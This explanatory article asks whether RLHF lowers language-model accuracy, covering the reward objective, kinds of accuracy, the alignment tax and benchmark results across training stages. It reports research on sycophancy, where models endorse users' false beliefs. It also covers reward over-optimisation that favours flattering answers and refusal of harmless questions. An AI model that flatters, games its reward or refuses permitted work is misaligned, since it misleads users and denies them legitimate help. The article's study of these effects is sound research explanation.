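# Does RLHF make language models less accurate, and should their reasoning be trained separately from their answers?

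## What are preference training, accuracy and a reasoning trace?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, a program that writes text, to give answers that people prefer. Companies use it to make chatbots helpful and, in part, to stop them from giving dangerous answers. A common objection is that this training necessarily makes a model less accurate because it rewards what people like. Under a related proposal, a less-filtered model would work out the problem, and developers would apply preference training only to the text that the user sees. Whether the objection is right depends on the kind of training and the kind of accuracy, and people use both terms loosely.

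### From raw text to preferred answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. They adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tulu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues,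 2024) calls the underlying problem an objective mismatch, because pretraining fits the statistics of text, while a user wants the model to fulfill a goal that often can't be written as a formula.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them by the same next-token method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT later followed. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and worked with a team of about 40 contractors.

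Writing an ideal answer is hard work, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better. So the contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. From the pairs they fitted a reward model: a second network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The fitting rests on an assumption about how people choose, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

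P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Only differences between scores matter, so a score has no absolute meaning and does not measure truth. It reflects the judgements of particular people, who often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and that their reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group about 70% of the time.

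Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π, the "policy", is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y for prompt x. E is the average over prompts and over the answers π generates, so the first term is the average score. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, normally after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has drifted from that copy. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that π generates. The divergence is zero if the two models are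 identical, and an answer that has become twice as likely contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one lets it move further to raise its score.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two main reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so its scores become unreliable when the policy moves far from that text. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The formula has no separate term for truth, so truth counts only to the extent that the people comparing answers notice and prefer it. Ouyang and colleagues did instruct their contractors to take it into account.

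Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. It rewrites the reward in terms of the probabilities that π and π_ref give to an answer, then trains the model directly on the pairs of answers. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and β still controls how far π drifts from π_ref.

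### Three kinds of training under one name

Used loosely, "RLHF" means nearly everything that happens to a model after pretraining. The term then covers three kinds of training with different aims, which causes much of the confusion about whether RLHF reduces accuracy.

Training for helpfulness rewards answers that do what the user asked, clearly and in a suitable tone. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests or to answer them safely. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of politely refusing to help a user build a bomb. Developers can use the same algorithm for both kinds of training by changing the set of requests and the instructions to the people who judge the answers. The two aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in such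 cases during training, and asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. InstructGPT is therefore good evidence about training for helpfulness but rather poor evidence about the drawbacks of teaching a model to refuse.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not use human preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against its tests, and the model receives a reward if the check succeeds. A rise in mathematics scores after this stage is therefore not due to preference training. Similarly, a drop in scores after safety training is not proof that training for helpfulness does damage.

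Released models have usually had all three. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its influential reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with a long run of reinforcement learning on verifiable problems, then supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, then a final run that mixed verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models. The effect of each stage is even harder to isolate in some newer recipes, where developers train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train one final model to reproduce all their skills. Comparing a base model with the released product measures the combined effect of all this training. To attribute a loss of accuracy to preference training, one needs to compare the model from just before that stage with the model from just after it.

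### Four meanings of accuracy

Which of two models is more accurate can depend on whether unanswered questions count. Suppose model A answers 60 questions on a 100-question test, gets 54 right and declines the rest, while model B answers all 100 and gets 70 right. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually counts a blank as a miss, so B scores 70% and A scores 54%. If only answered questions count, A scores 90% and B still scores 70%.

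The benchmark score is the first and most common meaning of accuracy, and people usually mean it when they say that training made a model "dumber". The share of questions that a model answers at all is a separate quantity, which safety training directly affects. The benchmark score alone doesn't distinguish refusals from mistakes. If A declined its 40 questions because they resembled dangerous ones, it became less useful but may not have lost any knowledge.

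Truthfulness concerns open-ended answers, which have no single correct option. Ouyang and colleagues measured it by how often a model made up information on tasks such as summarising, where the output should draw only on the input, and by its results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models tend to repeat falsehoods. They distinguished truthfulness from honesty, which they could not measure because they had no way of reading a model's beliefs to compare with its statements. Truthfulness also differs from informativeness, and a model can become more accurate in one sense while becoming less accurate in the other. When told to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the InstructGPT models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers.

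Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In Askell and colleagues' example, a calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it assigns 80% confidence. A model can score well and still be badly calibrated, as B would be if it assigned 95% confidence to every answer. A weak model can be perfectly calibrated if it assigns suitably low confidence to its doubtful answers. Calibration may matter more than a few benchmark points to a user deciding whether to check an answer.

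These quantities can move in opposite directions within one model. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, the model it was trained from, on tasks where the output should use only the supplied text. But during the same RLHF work, Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public benchmarks of reading and translation. "RLHF lowers accuracy" can therefore mean at least four claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

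### The reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its final answer. For 17 × 24, the trace might be "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, together 408", and the answer would be "408". The model writes both in a single process, one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the working in the trace affects the answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write a long trace before they answer. Many chat products show the user only the answer or a summary of the trace.

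Since the output has two parts, a developer can choose which part the reward depends on. According to *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on more efficient fine-tuning, verifiable rewards typically depend on whether the final answer is correct, even though the output may also include intermediate reasoning. The trace can then be clumsy, rude or full of wrong turns without lowering the score. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, contrast this with rewards for the logical validity of the intermediate steps. Rewarding or penalising the content of the trace is called process supervision. Preference training allows the same choice, because the people or the reward model judging an output can see all of it or only the part meant for the user.

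Hiding the trace from the judge does not fully shield it, however. Lambert explains that RLHF ordinarily gives one score to a whole completion and treats all its tokens as a single action. A reward for a pleasant answer therefore also reinforces the reasoning before it, even if no judge read that reasoning. To keep the trace unchanged, a developer has to take a further step, for example excluding its tokens from the update or using separate models for the reasoning and the answer. Developers routinely exclude tokens in supervised fine-tuning, where they leave the user's prompt out of the loss so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict questions.

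### The alignment tax

Researchers call what a developer gives up in making a model behave as intended the "alignment tax". The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI, and lists earlier discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017 and Paul Christiano in 2020. The wiki gives "safety tax" as another name, but that term is more useful in a narrower sense, for the part of the alignment tax that safety training causes.

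Askell and colleagues applied the idea of an alignment tax to language models by testing whether aligned models were weaker than "raw or unaligned models". They compared models with and without a long prompt of fourteen sample conversations, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a language benchmark, it caused a small loss that hardly varied with model size. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, and the researchers warned that heavier interventions might reduce performance more. Still, the programming results show that the tax can be negative, and that its sign can depend on the size of the model.

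Jan Leike, who co-led the team that built InstructGPT, described three kinds of alignment tax in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability relative to an unaligned baseline, as when the aligned model scores lower on a task than the base model. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who give feedback. Leike made a rough guess that InstructGPT cost between 5 and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and closer to three by the time he wrote. The claim that RLHF makes models less accurate concerns only the performance tax.

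Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when answering, to get back to the old score. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. A model that has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. In a second example, a model must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and Leike puts the tax at 40%. The extra computing is really 30%, because those tasks would have needed one answer each anyway. The measure is useful because it turns a drop in benchmark points into a cost that a company can compare with its other costs, but it assumes that more attempts will recover the lost score and that something can pick out the best attempt.

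This measure works badly for refusals, because a model that refuses a harmless question every time will still refuse it if it writes four answers instead of one. Leike counts the refusal of legitimate requests as a possible further performance tax. In human evaluations, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but he notes that this result does not account for content restrictions and other safety measures.

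## Must preference training lower accuracy?

Preference training does not have to lower accuracy. Under the exact solution to its objective, accuracy can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on whether correct answers tend to get higher rewards than incorrect ones. Some benchmark scores fall in practice, but these losses come from people's judgements and from imperfections in the training, and developers can at least partly change both.

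### What the objective does to a model's answers

RLHF maximises the average score minus β times the divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that does this best:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A common shorthand leaves out Z(x): π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to". Rewriting the objective for a single prompt as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*) shows that no other policy does better than π*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only if π is identical to π*.

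Ideal training of this kind only reweights the answers the reference model already gives. If one answer scores a point more than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(1/β). An answer the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly summarises recent research as showing that reinforcement learning redistributes probability among capabilities a model already has and does not add new ones.

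To find the effect on accuracy, let c(x, y) equal 1 if answer y is correct and 0 if it is not, so that the average of c is the model's expected accuracy on the prompt. The quantity 1/β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. When 1/β rises slightly, each answer's probability grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its score lies above or below the current average. Accuracy then changes at the rate

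d E[c] / d(1/β) = Cov(c, r)

which is the covariance of correctness and reward over answers from the policy at that value of β. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded property of an answer (their β is the 1/β used here). They apply it to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's mistaken belief.

Because c is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the mean score of correct answers minus the mean score of incorrect answers, where p is the current accuracy. The sign of that difference determines whether accuracy rises or falls. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a given difference changes accuracy fastest when the model is right half the time and very slowly when it is almost always right or almost always wrong.

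Whether preference training raises or lowers accuracy therefore depends on what raters reward. Shapira and colleagues tested this by taking questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and adding a wrong suggestion from the user. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had, so selecting by the same reward lowered accuracy on some questions and raised it on others. The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because every prompt contained a false belief and the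 researchers told the model whether to agree with it or correct it.

### A worked example

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.70 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.30. If the right answer scores one point higher, its weight becomes 0.70 × e, or about 1.90, against 0.30 for the wrong answer. Its probability rises to 1.90/2.20, or 0.86. If the wrong answer scores one point higher, the weights are 0.70 for the right answer and 0.82 for the wrong one, and the probability of the right answer falls to 0.46. If the scores are equal, it stays at 0.70.

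A test that checks only the model's most likely answer would miss a smaller loss. If the wrong answer scores only half a point higher, the right one falls to a probability of 0.59 but remains the most likely. Users who receive randomly sampled answers would still get the wrong one more often than before.

Now take many such questions, each with two possible answers, and suppose that raters favour whichever answer the model already gives the higher probability, again by one point. That answer is right on 70% of the questions. Training raises the model's confidence in it from 0.70 to 0.86, so calibration worsens by 16 percentage points, but the accuracy of the top answer stays at 70%. The accuracy of sampled answers rises from 58% to 65%, because the model gives its less likely answer less often. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this pattern in real models, which are often well calibrated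 after pretraining but can become less so when RLHF shifts probability towards the likelier answers. RLHF can also weaken a common check on confidence, which is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers differ. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that the damage to this check depends on the training recipe.

The direction of the effect can also reverse as training gets stronger. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.70 and a score of 1, and most wrong answers, with a combined probability of 0.29, score 0. The remaining wrong answer has probability 0.01 but scores 5, perhaps because it flatters the user. Right answers still have the higher mean score (1 against about 0.17), so gentle training helps, raising accuracy to 0.74 at β = 2. Stronger training lowers accuracy to 0.52 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = 0.5, where the model almost always gives the flattering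 answer. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare answers with extreme scores can reverse the effect in this way, so training on a reward model that favours correct answers on average can still lower accuracy under heavy optimisation.

### The argument from competing objectives

The best argument that preference training must lower accuracy is that pretraining has already made the model as good as it can be at one goal, so any change for the sake of a second goal cannot help with the first and will usually hurt. This is mathematically sound, since no policy can exceed one that already maximises a given quantity. Some researchers even include the conclusion in their definitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a phenomenon in which fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general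 performance".

The argument fails for accuracy because pretraining optimises the prediction of text, and much text is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. If the training text reflected those beliefs, a perfect predictor of text would assert it that often. A model that always gave the correct answer would be a better source of information, even though it would predict the text less well.

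On the two-answer questions above, training likewise made the model worse at prediction, even though the accuracy of its sampled answers rose from 58% to 65%. Its prediction error rose from 0.61 to 0.70 on a standard measure, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

The argument looks much stronger for text prediction itself, and Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found the decline it implies. They compared base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text that included web pages, research papers, news and chat data. The RLHF versions consistently predicted the text less well, even on chat data similar to their training data. The gap remained after the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on the text being predicted.

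Li and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may be fundamental, because a model that writes a long, coherent answer has to keep its own continuation predictable. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, and on average a quarter of an RLHF model's answers to the same prompt shared a passage about a sentence long. On text they had written themselves, the RLHF models gave their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. If Li and colleagues are right, preference training unavoidably makes a model worse at imitating arbitrary documents, a skill that is of little use to someone who asks a factual question.

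The argument would be stronger if the model were already optimal for correctness when preference training began. In mathematics and programming, a long run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brings a model closer to that point than pretraining does, so later preference training has less room to raise accuracy and more room to lower it. Even then, it might not lower accuracy, because it can choose between equally correct answers, such as a curt proof and a friendly one. The goals conflict only when the answer that raters prefer is not among the most accurate, as when a user wants a false belief confirmed or the correct answer is dangerous.

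### What the formula leaves out

The exact solution assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes chat answers friendlier also changes how the model translates text or handles code. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) therefore treats the alignment tax as forgetting. To a first approximation, a small training step damages another skill if it moves the parameters in a direction that increases the error on that skill, and has no effect on the skill if the two directions are at right angles. The divergence penalty only partly protects other skills, because developers compute it on the training prompts and it does not directly constrain the model's behaviour on other prompts.

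This kind of loss can occur even if every rating is correct, and it can vary widely between tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a small DPO experiment with average changes of −0.55 on an extraction task, −3.52 on a task that required JSON output and −30.16 on a routing task.

Errors in the reward model cause another kind of loss, which grows with the amount of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy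 and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose with the proxy score at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and at about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain is gone. (Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably breaks down very close to the starting point.) Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. The divergence penalty helped less than one might expect: it made training settle earlier but gave no better gold score at a given distance, so its effect was much like that of stopping early. The researchers warned that this result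 could be sensitive to their training settings.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each point gained on the proxy then raises the gold score by half a point on average, so the gold score still rises. For the gold score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, for example if a few unusual answers receive far too high a score, as in the flattery example above. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that observing over-optimisation is not enough to identify the mechanism that produced it.

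How far a developer can safely push also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, and show that a suitable method can come close to it. The gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once the model's divergence from the reference model (K) exceeds about the logarithm of the number of comparisons (log M), moving further away brings no additional benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the divergence that the data can support therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons. The researchers tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and it explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

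These experiments measure a simulated rater's approval, not correctness. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the "ground truth" in Gao and colleagues' study is itself a reward model, which limits any inference to deployed systems. The studies show that too much optimisation can lower the approval it was meant to raise. Accuracy will fall along with approval only to the extent that the raters were rewarding accuracy.

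More data does not help if raters cannot tell which answer is right. In the earlier question, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.70 and the wrong answer 0.30. If raters spot the error in 30% of comparisons and judge the rest by style, where the more polished wrong answer wins 60% of the time, they prefer the right answer in 58% of all comparisons (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40). Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, training then raises the right answer's probability to 0.76. If raters spot the error in only 10% of comparisons, they prefer the right answer 46% of the time, and its probability falls to 0.67. Training leaves the probability unchanged when raters spot the error in one comparison out of six. More comparisons from the same raters would only make the reward model reproduce their bias more exactly.

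Raters may also share the user's misconception and reward agreement because they think it is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and that separate raters would reduce it. According to *The Veto Variable*, a survey by Casper and others treats inconsistent and non-expert evaluators as a fundamental limitation of RLHF rather than an engineering defect. That description fits questions that nobody can readily check, but not mathematics problems with known solutions, because a program can check those answers. If the program rewarded wrong answers, Shapira and colleagues note, the mistake would be in how the check was specified.

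### Can the tax be negative?

Some alignment researchers argue that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that training a model to behave well also makes it more capable. A base model has knowledge it does not reliably use, because it may continue a question with more questions or imitate a poorly informed writer. If raters recognise good answers and reward them, the covariance is positive, and the same training improves both behaviour and accuracy. They add that AI companies adopted RLHF largely for commercial reasons, since the trained models were better at the tasks customers cared about. Askell and colleagues' programming results for larger models fit this view.

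Critics reply that the base model is the wrong baseline. A company that cared nothing for safety would still use RLHF, but would tell raters to judge only how useful an answer is. Requiring the model to be harmless as well adds a constraint, which cannot raise the best achievable performance and can easily lower it, most obviously because a refused question yields no correct answer. On this view, RLHF improves performance and the safety requirement reduces it, and calling the net result a negative tax hides the reduction.

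A related objection is that "useful" and "aligned" overlap so much in current chatbots that an improvement in both is unsurprising. A model that ignores instructions, for example, is neither useful nor aligned. Clear evidence of an alignment tax would be a base model that occasionally produced excellent work, given exactly the right prompt, and a trained version that reliably produced mediocre work. Even if alignment improved the model, there was still a tax if the developer could have gained more capability by spending the same money and computing on something else.

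The dispute is largely about which comparison matters. Comparing a model before and after preference training shows whether that stage lowers accuracy, and it could instead raise it. Isolating the effect of safety training requires comparing a model trained to be both helpful and safe with one trained only to be helpful. The critics' argument is much stronger for this second comparison, although it strictly applies only to the best achievable models. Real training falls short of the best, so a method invented for safety may also improve accuracy. A competitor with no interest in safety could then adopt the same method and eliminate the advantage.

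## What happens to benchmark scores after preference training?

Average benchmark scores usually rise after preference training in the model families whose developers publish results for every stage. Some individual scores fall, and which ones fall varies by model. The results also depend heavily on how researchers pose the questions and grade the answers, so the same model can appear to improve under one procedure and get worse under another.

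### Two studies from 2022

InstructGPT, though old, is still the standard example of accuracy lost through RLHF. Raters preferred the answers of its 175-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. When working from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 at that size. In automatic scoring of the largest models, nearly all of the TruthfulQA gain came at the RLHF stage. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was 25% for GPT-3, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 75% after RLHF.

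Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models on public language tests. The table below gives results at 175 billion parameters with few-shot prompts, which include some worked examples before the question. The first three tests are multiple choice, scored by the percentage of correct answers. The next three use F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. BLEU is a similar measure for translations.

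| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation of a passage) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a conclusion) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST (positive or negative sentiment) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| QuAC (a series of questions on one text), F1 | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
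| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage), F1 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage), F1 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, BLEU | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The plain RLHF model scored about 14 points lower than the supervised model on SQuAD, 13 lower on QuAC, and 8 lower on both DROP and translation. The version OpenAI called InstructGPT, shown in the last column, recovered most of the loss. The differences between stages are approximate because reinforcement learning started from a separate supervised run that had included some pretraining text.

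Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much more favourable result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on people's judgements of which answer was more helpful or more harmful, then averaged accuracy over seven tests, including HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). The small models got worse, which the researchers called a severe alignment tax. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and stayed level when it did. TriviaQA was the only test on which the large models did not improve. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the Python programming of models already fine-tuned on code. The researchers warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions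 about large ones.

Among the InstructGPT models trained with plain RLHF, however, the largest lost the most on SQuAD, DROP and translation when given few-shot prompts. The 175-billion-parameter model's SQuAD score fell 17.8 points relative to GPT-3, while the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models lost only 10.8 and 10.0 points. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size, while Bai and colleagues trained reward models with up to 52 billion parameters. The studies also used different tests. Apart from TruthfulQA, HellaSwag was the only accuracy test named in both, and Bai and colleagues' average included no translation and none of the reading tests on which InstructGPT lost most. A larger size may well help, but these two studies do not establish that a large model is safe from losses.

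### Scores after every stage in open models

Outsiders can rarely check what each training stage did to a commercial model. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) pointed out that post-training data was not public for any of the top 50 models on a popular leaderboard. They released their own data and a copy of the model after each stage. Starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, they applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each cell in the next table gives the scores after those three stages, in that order.

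| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 → 56.1 → 55.0 | 55.7 → 67.9 → 67.6 | – |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 69.7 → 68.7 → 69.0 | 82.6 → 84.8 → 85.0 | 88.0 → 88.8 → 88.6 |
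| DROP | 61.3 → 62.5 → 62.6 | 77.2 → 74.1 → 74.3 | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 81.4 → 78.6 → 79.2 | 87.3 → 88.4 → 88.0 | 93.3 → 93.9 → 92.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
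| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Average of the full set of tests | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |

DPO raised the average score at every model size, by between 2 and 4 points. Part of that gain came from AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a competitor's. Preference training aims to improve exactly this, and AlpacaEval scores rose by around 20 points at each size. Without AlpacaEval, DPO's average gain was 2.6 points at 8 billion parameters, 1.8 at 70 billion and 0.3 at 405 billion.

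The losses are scattered. Programming scores fell at 8 billion parameters, and DROP and PopQA scores fell at 70 billion. MATH scores rose about 10 points in the smallest model and fell 3.5 in the largest, again the reverse of what Bai and colleagues' results would suggest. Training with verifiable rewards more than made up for that loss. Only the safety score fell after DPO at all three sizes, even though the preference data included safety prompts.

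*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the same breakdown for a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. The model's last training stage mixed verifiable rewards with scores from an AI judge.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 → 60.6 → 66.5 | 70.5 → 74.5 → 76.0 |
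| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 |
| MMLU | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 |
| PopQA | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 45.8 → 48.6 → 46.2 | 55.7 → 57.6 → 58.1 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar precise instructions) | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 |
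| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 |

Preference training raised the harder mathematics, logic and programming scores at both model sizes. The consistent loss was in following precise instructions, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs, which reinforcement learning then reversed. When the team continued reinforcement learning for about three times as many steps on the 32-billion-parameter model, IFBench rose to 68.1 and AIME 2025 to 78.1, but AlpacaEval fell back to 69.1, its score before preference training.

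Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a related model that answers without a long reasoning trace, gained far more from DPO than Olmo 3 Think did. At 32 billion parameters, its MATH score rose from 74.4 to 86.6 and its AIME 2025 score from 8.2 to 23.3. Olmo 3 Think had less to gain because it had already learned from more than two million worked reasoning traces in supervised fine-tuning.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did find a loss on a more specialised test, which measured whether OLMo 3 could distinguish coherent descriptions of a source's methods from incoherent ones. The model scored 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.39 after DPO and 0.53 after the first round of training with verifiable rewards. At every stage, it was almost completely unable to tell when a source's statistics were fabricated.

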